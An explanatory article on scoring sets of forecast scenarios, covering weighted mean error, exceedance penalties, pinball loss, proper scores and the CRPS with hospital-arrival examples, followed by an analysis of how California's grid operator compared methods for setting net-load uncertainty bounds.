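# Scoring a Set of Forecast Scenarios: Mean Error and Penalties for Missed Extremes

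## What a set of scenarios is and how such a forecast is scored

A scenario set is a finite list of possible values, or possible paths over time, for one quantity, such as next year's inflation or tomorrow's demand for electricity. Forecasters issue a set when a single number would hide too much of their uncertainty. A score is a number, computed once the outcome is known, that measures how well the forecast agrees with it. Forecasters use scores to find faults in their methods, and their customers use them to choose between competing forecasters. Most scores are penalties, so lower is better.

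The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for April, for example, set out three scenarios because the conflict in the Middle East had made energy prices very hard to predict. Reuters (2026) reported that in the least inflationary scenario, inflation peaks at a little over 3.5% at the end of 2026 and then falls to a little below 2%. The Bank normally publishes one central forecast. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor, a member of the Bank's rate-setting committee, could recall only one other exception, in May 2020, just after the Covid pandemic broke out.

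### The forms a forecast can take

Suppose a hospital wants to know how many patients will arrive at its emergency department next Friday. A point forecast is one number, say 80. A forecast range is a low and a high value, say 60 to 100, and it means little without a probability, such as 90%, that the outcome will fall inside it. A quantile forecast is a value and the probability that the outcome will not exceed it. If the forecaster gives 100 as the 95% quantile, they see a 5% chance of more than 100 arrivals. A 90% range with equal risk at each end therefore runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile.

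A scenario set with probabilities might be 60 arrivals with a 25% chance, 80 with 50% and 100 with 25%. This is a coarse but complete probability distribution, so a scorer can treat it as one. Weather services produce something similar when they run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. Ideally, each run is an equally likely scenario, according to *Forecast verification*, a guide by the JWGFVR, a working group of meteorologists.

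Without probabilities, the same three numbers commit the forecaster to much less. In *Making scenarios add up*, Bank of England staff describe a scenario as "one possible path among many" and warn that it can be hard to judge how plausible or extreme it is without some sense of the overall risks. A scorer can still measure how far each scenario was from the outcome, but has to assume the weights, usually equal ones. An outcome of 115 does not refute a set that ran from 60 to 100, because the forecaster never stated how often outcomes would fall outside that range.

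Scenarios that are paths are harder to score. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025), a paper on matching forecasts to their uses, gives the example of a set of paths that is accurate for each date separately but wrong about how one date depends on the last. Such a set will score well date by date but will still mislead anyone who needs the chance that the path crosses a threshold along the way.

### A good centre against missed extremes

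People who ask for several scenarios usually want the set to be close to what happens, and they do not want the outcome to fall far beyond every scenario in it.

The natural measure of closeness is the weighted mean error, which averages the absolute distance from each scenario to the outcome using the scenarios' weights. The measure for the extremes is the exceedance, the amount by which the outcome lies above the highest forecast value or below the lowest. It is zero if the outcome lies between them. Here are both measures for two sets of equally weighted hospital scenarios.

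| Arrivals on the day | Tight set: 78, 80, 82 | Wide set: 60, 80, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | mean error 1.3, exceedance 0 | mean error 13.3, exceedance 0 |
| 95 | mean error 15, exceedance 13 | mean error 18.3, exceedance 0 |
| 105 | mean error 25, exceedance 23 | mean error 25, exceedance 5 |

The tight set has a much lower mean error on an ordinary day. On the worst day the two sets tie on mean error, although one came within 5 of the outcome and the other missed by 23. The tie reflects a general property of mean error. Whatever the outcome, moving every scenario to the set's weighted average never raises the mean error, so a forecaster scored only on mean error has no reason to include an extreme case.

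Scoring by exceedance alone has the opposite defect, because a forecaster can avoid any penalty by offering scenarios of 0 and 10,000 arrivals. Someone who cares about both aims can add an exceedance penalty, proportional to the exceedance, to the mean error. The penalty per unit of exceedance then determines how much it is worth widening the scenarios.

### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

A forecast's stated probabilities set a standard for how wide its ranges should be. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast range or, for a one-sided bound such as a 95% quantile, on the safe side of the bound. Ranges labeled 90% should cover about 90% of outcomes, and if they cover 99%, they are too wide. Calibration is the general term for this agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Sharpness is how narrow the forecast range is, and one can measure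 it before any outcome is known.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argued that a forecaster should aim for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated. They used a simulation to show why calibration is not enough. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a number representing the current state of the weather from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It then drew the outcome from a second bell curve, centred on that state and also with variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew the state and reported the second curve. A "climatological" forecaster ignored the state and always reported the long-run distribution of outcomes, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2. Two other forecasters made errors that roughly cancelled out over time.

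The calibration test recorded, in each round, the probability the forecaster had given to values up to the one that occurred. For a calibrated forecaster, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they did almost perfectly for all four forecasters. The ideal and climatological forecasters' 90% ranges both cover 90% of outcomes, but the ideal forecaster's range is about 3.3 units wide and the climatological forecaster's is about 4.7. The narrower range is more useful for making decisions, and the two forecasters differ only in sharpness.

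Coverage is also easy to fake. A forecaster can reach almost exactly 95% without giving any useful information by issuing nineteen extremely wide ranges and one extremely narrow one.

### The pinball loss

A score for quantile forecasts has to charge for misses on both sides, at different rates. The pinball loss does this. For a quantile at level $t$, a forecast $q$ and an outcome $y$, it is

$$L_t(q,y)=\begin{cases} t\,(y-q) & \text{if } y>q,\\ (1-t)\,(q-y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

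The hospital's 95% quantile is 100. If 110 patients arrive, the forecast was 10 too low and the loss is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. If 90 arrive, the forecast was 10 too high and the loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, one nineteenth as much. The forecaster expects most outcomes to fall below the 95% quantile, but they still incur a small loss because otherwise the forecaster could avoid any loss by naming a very high number, such as 10,000.

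With these two rates, a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by reporting the true quantile. Suppose the forecaster names a value and believes there is a 20% chance that arrivals will exceed it. Raising the forecast slightly reduces the penalty by 0.95 per unit in the 20% of cases where arrivals are above it, an average reduction of 0.19. It adds 0.05 per unit in the other 80%, an average increase of 0.04. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected penalty until the chance of arrivals exceeding it falls to 5%. At that point the average reduction (0.05 × 0.95) equals the average increase (0.95 × 0.05), and raising the forecast further increases the expected penalty.

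The same argument works at every level. Write $F(q)$ for the probability that the outcome is at or below $q$. As $q$ rises, the expected loss changes at the rate

$$(1-t)\,F(q)-t\,\bigl(1-F(q)\bigr)=F(q)-t,$$

which is negative below the true quantile, zero at it and positive above. For $t$ = 0.5 the two rates are equal, the pinball loss is half the absolute error, and the best report is the median, the value that the outcome is as likely to exceed as not.

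Other scores share this property. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Tilmann Gneiting (2011) explains that the true quantile remains the best report when the forecast and outcome are first transformed by any increasing function, such as a logarithm. The transformation changes how much a miss of 10 counts when the quantity is small or large. Gneiting traces the basic result to a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer.

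### Scores that suit the quantity

A forecaster minimizes expected squared error by reporting the mean of their distribution, expected absolute error by reporting the median, and expected pinball loss by reporting the quantile the loss targets. People often mix these up, which can reverse a ranking of forecasts.

Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a very volatile asset price and compared three forecasters who predicted it a day ahead. The "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and reported the true mean each day. The other two ignored the market. The "optimist" always predicted 5 and the "pessimist" always predicted 0.05. The statistician had the lowest mean squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had the lowest mean absolute error, at 0.96 against 0.97 for the statistician.

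The prices were mostly small with occasional large jumps, so their median was less than half their mean. The statistician was therefore reporting the wrong quantity for that score. A fourth forecaster with the same knowledge reported the median, scored 0.86 and beat the other three. Gneiting recommends naming the quantity or the score before the forecaster starts work.

A tutorial for the software library `scores` makes a similar point with two invented forecasts of the same 1,000 outcomes, one of which tends to run low and the other high. As forecasts of the mean, they are practically equal, with squared errors of 5.40 and 5.38. Scored as forecasts of the 90% quantile, with some extra weight on high values, they get 0.77 and 0.12 (lower is better), because the one that runs high is much better suited to predicting high values.

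For some quantities, no scoring function makes the true value the best report. Gneiting proved that this is true of the average outcome in, say, the worst 5% of cases, known in finance as conditional value-at-risk, when it is reported on its own. A scorer can check a stated 95% quantile with such a function, but not a lone forecast of the average outcome beyond that quantile.

### Proper scores

A score is proper if its expected value is best when the forecaster reports what they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, set out the general theory and show that the pinball loss is proper for quantiles. The interval score, which combines two pinball losses to judge a range, is also proper.

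The weighted mean error lacks this property. Suppose a forecaster believes that 60, 80 and 100 arrivals are equally likely. Reporting exactly that gives an expected mean error of 17.8, while reporting only 80 gives 13.3. The dishonest report gets the better score, and the hospital, which may have wanted the scenarios to plan for a day with 100 patients, never hears about that day. This can happen without bad faith, because a team that keeps tuning its model to lower this score will end up with the same report.

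A forecaster cannot expect to improve a proper score by reporting something other than what they actually believe. Two proper scores can still rank the same forecasters differently because they weight kinds of error differently, so propriety alone is not enough to choose a score.

### Why one outcome is not enough

A single outcome cannot show whether a probability such as 95% was correct. Suppose a forecast puts the 95% quantile of Friday's patient arrivals at 100, and 110 patients arrive. The quantile may have been wrong, or it may have been right, since arrivals should exceed a correct 95% quantile about one day in twenty. One outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecaster called that outcome impossible. Scorers therefore average over many forecasts.

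Checking a 95% quantile forecast takes a good deal more than twenty outcomes. If the quantile is correct every time and the outcomes are independent, there is still about a 36% chance that none of twenty outcomes exceeds it, and about a 26% chance that two or more do. If outcomes actually exceed the quantile 10% of the time, twice as often as they should, there is about a 12% chance that none of the twenty does.

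Forecasts are hard to assess in fields where outcomes come slowly. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) argue in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* that published win probabilities for American presidential candidates have this problem, since there is a new outcome only every four years.

Averages are also misleading when the forecasters have faced different situations. Gneiting and Raftery point out that weather is much easier to predict in some places and seasons than in others, so a forecaster who worked through a calm summer may have a better average than a more skilful one who worked through the winter storms. Their scores are directly comparable only if both forecast the same days. JWGFVR adds that when results from different conditions are pooled, the most common conditions dominate the average, so a method that fails in rare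 severe weather can look sound over the whole year.

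## Five scenarios scored by hand: mean error plus exceedance penalties

The weighted mean error and the exceedance penalties add up to a single score. For scenarios $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ that sum to 1, and an outcome $y$, it is

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,|x_i-y| \;+\; U\,(y-x_{\max})_+ \;+\; L\,(x_{\min}-y)_+ .$$

The small plus sign means "zero if negative", so the second term applies only when the outcome is above the highest scenario, and the third only when it is below the lowest. The scorer sets the penalties per unit, $U$ and $L$, in advance. This type of score is common and has no single author or settled name.

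The hospital now has five scenarios for Friday's arrivals: 80, 95, 100, 108 and 130. Each has a weight of 0.2, and both penalties are 3.6 per patient. If 103 patients arrive, the scenarios miss by 23, 8, 3, 5 and 27, an average of 13.2. Since 103 lies within the scenarios' range, no penalty applies and the score is 13.2. If 150 arrive, the misses average 47.4. The outcome is also 20 above the highest scenario, which adds a penalty of 20 × 3.6 = 72, for a total of 119.4.

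A rival forecaster simply writes down 100 five times.

| Arrivals | 80, 95, 100, 108, 130 | 100 five times |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | 13.2 + 0 = 13.2 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| 150 | 47.4 + 72 = 119.4 | 50 + 180 = 230 |

On the bad Friday, the two forecasts have similar mean errors, 47.4 against 50, but the penalty widens the gap between their scores to more than 110 points. The rival still scores 10.2 points better on every ordinary Friday, so the ranking depends on how often bad Fridays occur. If every Friday brought either 103 or 150 patients, the rival would have the better average as long as 150 came up less than about 8.4% of the time, or one Friday in twelve.

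### Where the best scenarios lie

The weights and penalties determine exactly where a forecaster should put each scenario. Look at the terms that involve the highest one. If the outcome is lower, each unit of distance costs $w$. If the outcome is higher, each unit costs $w$ through the mean error and another $U$ through the penalty. These are the two rates of a pinball loss, multiplied by a constant, at the level

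$$t=\frac{w+U}{2w+U}.$$

With $w$ = 0.2 and $U$ = 3.6, the rates are 0.2 and 3.8, so $t$ = 3.8/4 = 0.95. The forecaster does best by placing the highest scenario at the 95% quantile of their beliefs and the lowest at the quantile of level $w/(2w+L)$, which here is 5%. The scenarios in between have no exceedance penalty, so a miss in either direction adds 0.2 per unit to the score, and the best place for each is the median.

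The whole score is therefore a sum of pinball losses. *Evaluating quantile assessments* (2009) studied a linear family of such scores for several quantiles at once and found that they give forecasters proper incentives. With fixed weights, a forecaster therefore cannot expect to improve the combined score by misreporting their 5% quantile, median or 95% quantile, but the score does not measure anything else they know.

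A scorer who wants a particular level can turn the formula round: $U=w(2t-1)/(1-t)$. For five equally weighted scenarios this gives the following.

| Penalty per unit, $U$ | Best place for the highest scenario |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% quantile (the median) |
| 1 | 86% quantile |
| 1.6 | 90% quantile |
| 3.6 | 95% quantile |
| 7.6 | 97.5% quantile |
| 19.6 | 99% quantile |

Even with a penalty of 1, five times the weight on each scenario, the outcome lands above the whole set about one time in seven. The level also depends on the number of scenarios. If $U$ stays at 3.6 but the set grows from five scenarios to twenty, the weight on each falls to 0.05 and the level rises to 98.6%. With three scenarios, it is 92%. A penalty copied from one exercise to another therefore sets a different level if the number of scenarios differs.

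A hospital manager who staffs for the highest scenario will have idle nurses on quiet days and overcrowding on busy ones. Setting $U$ to 3.6 treats one patient too many as 19 times as bad as one place too many. If the true ratio is nearer 4 to 1, $U$ should be 0.6 and the highest scenario should be at the 80% quantile.

No finite penalty makes the highest scenario a worst case. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 3% chance of a mass accident that brings 150 patients, and is otherwise sure that no more than 120 will come. With $U$ at 3.6, they should leave the accident out, because the number of patients would exceed 120 only 3% of the time, and a higher top scenario improves the expected score only if that chance is above 5%. The same is true of an accident that brings 500. A hospital that wants to hear about the accident has to raise the penalty above 6.3 or ask about it separately.

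### The cost of width and the idle middle

On the ordinary Friday, 10 of the 13.2 points come from the two end scenarios. For any outcome between them, their distances to it add up to the width of the set, 50, and each distance has a weight of 0.2. A wider set makes exceedance penalties less likely, but each unit of width adds 0.2 points to the score every week. The two end terms together equal exactly 0.2 times the interval score for a 90% range.

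The three middle scenarios affect the combined score much less. For a forecaster who believes that arrivals follow a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 15, the table gives the long-run average of the combined score for three sets of scenarios they might issue. It also includes the CRPS, a score explained below, for comparison.

| Set issued | Average combined score | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|
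| 75, 100, 100, 100, 125 | 19.6 | 9.4 |
| 81, 92, 100, 108, 119 | 21.3 | 8.7 |
| 100 five times | 55.1 | 12.0 |

The penalty achieves its main purpose, since writing 100 five times now scores very badly. But the best-scoring set has three identical scenarios. The second set, spread evenly through the forecaster's beliefs, gives the hospital far more information about a typical week and scores 9% worse.

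Squaring the errors does not fix this. The average squared error of a set equals the squared error of its average plus the variance of the scenarios. For the original five scenarios and 103 arrivals, it is 271.2, of which 271.04 is variance, so almost the entire penalty comes from the differences among the scenarios. *Fast and interpretable electricity consumption scenario generation for individual consumers* (2024) rejected squared error because always predicting the expected value would be optimal, and the scenarios would then understate how much a household's consumption varies. *Prediction scores*, part of the documentation for the statistics package inlabru, similarly notes that deliberately adding a variance penalty to the squared error lets a forecaster improve the score by cutting the stated variance to zero.

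### Three ways to break the score

The combined score is simple enough that people will alter it, and three small changes ruin it.

Letting forecasters choose their own weights would let them reflect which scenarios they think likelier, but it would also let them avoid the exceedance penalties. Suppose a set gives weight 1 to 100 patients and weight 0 to both 0 and 1,000. The two decoys add nothing to the mean error, but they prevent a penalty at either end. The set scores 3 if 103 patients arrive and 50 if 150 arrive. It beats the honest set on both Fridays, since that set scores 13.2 and 119.4.

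A minimum weight makes the trick less effective but doesn't prevent it. The same is true of requiring equal weights without fixing the number of scenarios. A forecaster could submit a hundred scenarios, 98 of them at 100 and the others at 50 and 200, each with a weight of 0.01. That set scores 4.4 on the ordinary Friday and 50.5 on the bad one. The scorer has to fix both the number of scenarios and their weights, or use a score that treats the weights as probabilities.

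Averaging the scenarios first and then measuring a single error is easier to code. *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (2024) warns that the mean error of a set's members is not the error of their mean. The five scenarios average 102.6, so on the ordinary Friday the error of the mean is 0.4, while the mean error is 13.2. On the bad Friday both are 47.4, before the penalty.

The two agree whenever all the scenarios fall on the same side of the outcome, and differ only when the scenarios bracket it. Bracketing is an advantage for a forecast that someone intends to average. *Quantile Evaluation, Sensitivity to Bracketing, and Sharing Business Payoffs* even requires that a group's combined quantile outscore a randomly chosen member's only when the members' forecasts bracket the outcome. But scoring a scenario set by the error of its average does not penalize spread. The scenarios 0, 0,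 0, 0 and 500 average 100. They score 3 and 50 on the two Fridays with no penalty, although none of them is within 100 patients of the ordinary outcome.

If the scorer drops the absolute value and averages signed errors (scenario minus outcome), the ordinary Friday's errors of −23, −8, −3, +5 and +27 average −0.4. The bad Friday's errors average −47.4. Adding the penalty of 72 gives 24.6, so forecasting too low offsets part of the penalty. Four scenarios at 0 and one at 200 would score −63 on the ordinary Friday, better than a perfect forecast.

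Taking the absolute value after averaging just gives the error of the average scenario again. Signed errors also cancel between days, so a forecast that is 50 too high on Monday and 50 too low on Tuesday has an average error of zero. The average signed error is still worth reporting separately from the score, because a value far from zero indicates a steady bias.

### The CRPS: mean error minus spread

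The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, keeps the weighted mean error and gives the forecaster some credit for spread. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces it to Matheson and Winkler in 1976 and describes it as strictly proper. For a scenario set it is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sum_i w_i|x_i-y|-\frac12\sum_i\sum_j w_iw_j|x_i-x_j| .$$

*From Samples to Scenarios* (Dai, Xu et al., 2025) uses this weighted form to score a model that outputs a list of possible futures with a probability for each. The double sum runs over every ordered pair, including each scenario paired with itself. For the hospital's five scenarios, the average distance is 18.08, half of which is 9.04. The CRPS is therefore 13.2 − 9.04 = 4.16 on the ordinary Friday and 47.4 − 9.04 = 38.36 on the bad one. Five copies of 100 have no spread to subtract, so they score 3 and 50 on the same two days.

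A scenario with weight 0 drops out of both sums, so adding one as a decoy no longer helps. A set with all its weight on 100 scores the same whether or not it also includes 0 and 1,000.

The CRPS subtracts a term for spread, but this doesn't reward forecasters for issuing enormous spreads. ECMWF's *A hydrologist's guide to the CRPS*, a memo from the European weather centre for people who forecast rivers, explains why using a second way to calculate the score. Adding up the scenarios' weights from the lowest value to the highest gives a staircase that rises from 0 to 1. The outcome gives a staircase with a single step from 0 to 1 at the observed value. The CRPS is the area between the two staircases, with the vertical gap squared at every point. The calculation for an outcome of 103 arrivals is as follows.

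| Stretch of arrivals | Gap | Length | Gap × length | Gap² × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 95 | 0.2 | 15 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| 95 to 100 | 0.4 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 100 to 103 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.08 |
| 103 to 108 | 0.4 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 108 to 130 | 0.2 | 22 | 4.4 | 0.88 |
| Total | | | 13.2 | 4.16 |

Without the squaring, the area is the weighted mean error. *A new example for a proper scoring rule* (2019) covers a family of scores that differ in their exponent. An exponent of 2 gives the CRPS, and an exponent of 1 gives a score whose expected value is best when the forecast is the median.

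The squaring is what makes honesty pay. Pick any threshold, say 110 arrivals, and let $G$ be the forecaster's real probability that the outcome is at or below it and $F$ the probability they report. The expected gap without squaring is $G(1-F)+(1-G)F$. This is a straight line in $F$, so the best report is always 0 or 1, whichever side of one half $G$ falls on. Do that at every threshold and all the weight ends up at the median. The expected squared gap is

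$$G(1-F)^2+(1-G)F^2=(F-G)^2+G(1-G),$$

which is smallest when $F=G$. No amount of extra width can beat the truth, because any departure from it at any threshold adds to the area.

Moving the hospital's highest scenario from 130 to 1,000 on the ordinary Friday raises the mean error by 174 and the spread credit by only 139.2, so the score worsens by 34.8, or 0.04 per unit. When the outcome lies above the highest scenario, each unit that the scenario moves up improves the score by 0.36, nine times as much. The best place for the highest scenario is therefore the 90% quantile. The same calculation puts the other four at the 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% quantiles.

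| Scenario | Combined score, $U=L=3.6$ | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 10% |
| Second | 50% | 30% |
| Middle | 50% | 50% |
| Fourth | 50% | 70% |
| Highest | 95% | 90% |

These levels are the midpoints of five equal slices of probability. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026), a paper on financial portfolios, describes the CRPS as twice the average of the pinball losses over all levels. Each of five equally weighted scenarios represents all the levels in one slice, and the midpoint is the best single level to represent them.

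A forecast whose centre is wrong can also score better if it is wider. The Ecological Forecasting Initiative, which uses CRPS to score entries to its forecasting challenge, calculated the score for bell curves with different centres and widths. The best standard deviation is about 1.2 times the distance between the centre and the outcome. If the centre is 10 patients off, a standard deviation of 12 scores better than one of 5 or 30.

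A drawback of the CRPS is that it penalizes missed extremes less than the combined score does. For each patient above the highest scenario, the CRPS rises by 1 and the combined score by 4.6. On the bad Friday, the five copies of 100 therefore score 11.64 worse than the spread set under the CRPS and 110.6 worse under the combined score. Weighted versions of the CRPS can emphasize extremes more and remain proper.

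### Small sets and the "fair" correction

Many scenario sets are random draws, like the runs of a weather model, and the plain CRPS puts small sets of this kind at a disadvantage. On average, five draws from exactly the right distribution score 20% worse than the distribution itself, and fifty draws score 2% worse. The "fair" CRPS removes this disadvantage by dividing the sum of distances by $n(n-1)$ instead of $n^2$, which leaves out each scenario's zero distance to itself. For the hospital's five scenarios, this raises the credit from 9.04 to 11.3 and lowers the scores to 1.9 and 36.1.

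With the correction, wide spread can again go unpenalized in a set of two forecasts. *DLESyM-Ocean* (2026), a paper on a machine-learning model of the upper ocean and sea ice, shows that the fair score is exactly zero whenever the two members bracket the outcome, however far apart they are. If 80 patients arrive at a hospital, a forecast of 60 and 100 gets a perfect score, and so does a forecast of 0 and 10,000. If both members miss on the same side, only the nearer one affects the score, so training on it doesn't push a model to move the farther one.

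Larger sets have a similar fault. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), which describes a machine-learning weather model trained on this kind of score, notes that when all members but one equal the observed value, the fair CRPS is the same wherever the remaining member lies. The paper's remedy is an "almost fair" CRPS, which is mostly the fair score with a little of the plain one. With 5% of the plain score, the pair 0 and 10,000 would score 125 and the pair 60 and 100 would score 0.5.

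The fair CRPS suits random draws, but deliberately chosen scenarios should be scored with the plain CRPS. The best five scenarios under the plain CRPS are the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% quantiles, whereas under the fair version they are the 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% quantiles. A forecaster scored with the fair version therefore does best by pushing the end scenarios out to the limits of what is possible.

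### What the CRPS leaves out

Modellers now train on the CRPS as well as reporting it. In *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score*, Ephrati and Woodfield (2025) tested this on a toy atmosphere with eight slow variables, each coupled to 32 fast ones. Their simplified model replaced the fast variables with random disturbances, which they tuned until sets of forecast paths had a low CRPS against the full simulation. The tuned model was accurate and sharp, and its short-term forecasts beat those of the usual method, which fits the model's rate of change at each instant. This is good evidence that training on the score can give a model a useful spread, although a toy system is an easy test.

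According to ECMWF, a bad CRPS could come from too much spread, too little spread, a steady bias, or an occasional member that is wildly wrong. The score doesn't show which, so the memo recommends a separate check for each, including the pinball loss for anyone who cares mainly about the extreme members.

A biased forecaster can also get a decent score. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) analyzed 6,761 expert forecasts and found that the CRPS penalizes poor calibration less than the Classical Model does, an established method that weights experts by their record on test questions. They attributed this to the CRPS being insensitive to forecasts that are consistently too high or too low. In the hospital example, a forecaster who reports the right bell curve, but always 3 patients too high, adds only about 2% to their average CRPS,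 though a calibration test over a few hundred Fridays would detect the bias.

Scoring each day separately also misses how a scenario's values connect from one day to the next. ECMWF's memo constructs a ten-day river forecast with eleven members that agree on the total volume of water but not on the day of the peak. It then builds a second set by sorting the members' values for each day and joining the lowest values into one path, the next lowest into another, and so on. Both sets contain the same numbers on every day, so their daily CRPS is identical, but the second set implies that the river will be high throughout or low throughout. Scored on total flow over the ten days, the original set gets 127 and the rearranged one 438. The combined score has the same weakness if it is applied day by day. The remedy for both is to score the total, the peak or whatever other feature of the path the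 user needs.

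## California's grid operator: coverage, requirement and exceedance

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs the electricity grid for most of the state, must decide how much generating capacity to have ready. Preparing for the highest forecast scenario means paying for power stations that sit idle on most days. CAISO's staff and critics have tried several ways of scoring the forecasts behind that decision.

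CAISO has to forecast the error in its own net load forecasts. Net load is electricity demand minus wind and solar output, and other power stations have to supply it. CAISO forecasts net load for each 15-minute interval and then, closer to delivery, for each 5-minute interval within it. The error is the later forecast minus the earlier one, so a positive error means other stations have to produce more than planned. CAISO sets an upper bound at the 97.5th percentile of this error and a lower bound at the 2.5th, so 95% of errors should fall between them.

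CAISO then pays power stations to keep capacity in reserve to cover the bounds. If the upper bound is too high, CAISO buys reserve it rarely needs. If the bound is too low, CAISO has to buy expensive power at short notice or run short. CAISO also uses the bounds in an hourly test of the utilities across the western United States that trade in its real-time market. A utility without enough flexible capacity to pass faces limits on its trade with the others, so a needlessly wide bound can cut it off from cheap power.

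### Two ways to set the bounds

Until February 2023, CAISO used what it calls the histogram method. It collected the errors for the same hour of the day over the last 40 weekdays, or the last 20 weekend days, and read off the two percentiles. The bound for six in the evening was therefore much the same whether the day was calm or stormy.

Its replacement, mosaic quantile regression, uses the day's forecasts. Quantile regression minimizes the pinball loss, so its curve follows a chosen quantile instead of the average. The method fits separate curves for demand, solar and wind errors, using the previous 180 days. It combines the three results with the historical percentiles into a single number, the "mosaic" variable, and a final regression estimates the extremes of the net load error from that number.

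CAISO's market monitor rebuilt the method and compared it with the histogram. Jeong (2023), in *Review of mosaic quantile regression for estimating net load uncertainty*, found reasons to doubt that the regression had learned much. Only 35% of its coefficients for the 15-minute market were statistically different from zero. A weekend bound was estimated from about 205 past observations, and an estimate of the 97.5th percentile depends mainly on the most extreme 2.5%, or about five.

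Without caps, the regression produced bounds as extreme as −870,000 and 400,000 MW. The highest demand in CAISO's area in the first seven months of 2026 was 43,625 MW, according to CAISO's *Extended Day-Ahead Market Performance July Report* (2026). To prevent such extreme bounds, CAISO caps them using the 99th percentile of recent errors. Jeong's main comparison used the capped version and gave the histogram the same 180 days of data as the regression.

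### The four measures

Jeong judged each bound by four averages:

- Coverage is the share of errors that stayed within the bound.
- Requirement is the average size of the bound, and so the amount of reserve it calls for.
- Closeness is the average distance between the bound and the error, on whichever side the error fell.
- Exceedance is the average distance by which errors passed the bound, counting only the intervals in which they did.

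This exceedance differs from the one in earlier sections, which is zero when the outcome stays inside the range, so it is called average exceedance here. These results are for the upper bound in the 15-minute market from February to September 2023. The evening peak runs from 4 p.m. to 9 p.m.

| | Coverage | Requirement (MW) | Closeness (MW) | Average exceedance (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hours, regression | 96% | 1,367 | 1,337 | 320 |
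| All hours, histogram | 97% | 1,510 | 1,464 | 310 |
| Evening peak, regression | 95% | 1,765 | 1,604 | 424 |
| Evening peak, histogram | 96% | 1,801 | 1,632 | 375 |

Jeong concluded that the histogram was slightly more reliable and the regression slightly cheaper. However, both fell short of their target. Jeong compared these coverages with 95%, but that is the target for the two bounds together, and each bound alone should cover 97.5%. Over all hours, the upper and lower bounds each covered 96% of errors with the regression and 97% with the histogram. About 8% of errors therefore fell outside the regression's range and 6% outside the histogram's, compared with a target of 5%.

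Closeness is a poor guide to the quality of a bound because it is the bound's mean absolute error, which is lowest when the bound is the median. If errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 700 MW, a correct 97.5% bound is 1,372 MW and has a closeness of about 1,385 MW. A bound of zero has a closeness of about 560 MW, but it leaves the grid short half the time. The regression's lower closeness is therefore not evidence that its bounds are better.

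### One score from three averages

Coverage, requirement and average exceedance do combine into a proper score. For an upper bound $q$ at level $t$ and an error $y$, the pinball loss can be written in one line:

$$L_t(q,y)=(1-t)(q-y)+(y-q)_+ .$$

Above the bound, the two terms add up to $t(y-q)$, as in the earlier definition. Now average over all intervals. The average of $q$ is the requirement, and the average of $(y-q)_+$ is the share of misses times the average exceedance. This gives

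$$\text{mean loss}=(1-t)\times\text{requirement}+\text{share of misses}\times\text{average exceedance}-(1-t)\times\text{mean error}.$$

The last term depends only on what happened, so it is the same for both methods and doesn't affect their ranking. The lower bound works the same way with the signs reversed. At $t$ = 0.975, each megawatt of reserve adds 0.025 to the loss and each megawatt of shortfall adds 1, which is 40 times as much.

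| | 0.025 × requirement | Misses × average exceedance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hours, regression | 34.2 | 12.8 | 47.0 |
| All hours, histogram | 37.8 | 9.3 | 47.1 |
| Evening peak, regression | 44.1 | 21.2 | 65.3 |
| Evening peak, histogram | 45.0 | 15.0 | 60.0 |

Over all hours, the methods score almost the same. The histogram's reserve requirement is 143 MW higher, but its misses are rarer and slightly smaller, which almost exactly offsets the extra reserve. At the evening peak, when the grid is under most strain, the histogram scores about 8% better.

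Jeong reported coverage only to the nearest percentage point, and with so few misses, the rounding matters. A reported 96% could be anything from 95.5% to 96.5%, which can change the regression's all-hours sum by up to 1.6 in either direction. Over all hours, either method could therefore be about 3 MW ahead. At the peak, the histogram is ahead for any true figures consistent with the rounding.

Closeness gives a way around the rounded coverage. It equals the requirement, minus the mean error, plus twice the shortfall term, which is the miss share times the average exceedance. The mean error is the same for both methods, so the gaps in closeness and requirement determine the gap in the shortfall term. Over all hours, the regression's closeness is 127 MW lower than the histogram's and its requirement is 143 MW lower, so its shortfall term must be 8 MW higher, rather than the 3.5 MW in the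 table. That puts the histogram ahead by about 4 MW over all hours and, by the same calculation, about 3 MW at the peak. The 8 MW is slightly more than rounding can explain, so the size of the lead is uncertain, but I would take the histogram to be the better method for the 15-minute upper bound in 2023.

In the 5-minute market, where errors are far smaller, the regression was about 0.3 MW better on the upper bound over all hours. Jeong recommended that CAISO consider returning to the histogram for its current uses while it developed something better.

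### Hscore: averaging 84 numbers

CAISO kept the regression and looked for a clearer way to compare methods. Motley (2024) told CAISO's Market Surveillance Committee, a panel of outside experts, that no single observable metric captured accuracy, cost and reliability together. The presentation, *Evaluating Uncertainty Requirement Performance*, proposed a "hierarchical score", or Hscore, and reported that the regression consistently outperformed the histogram.

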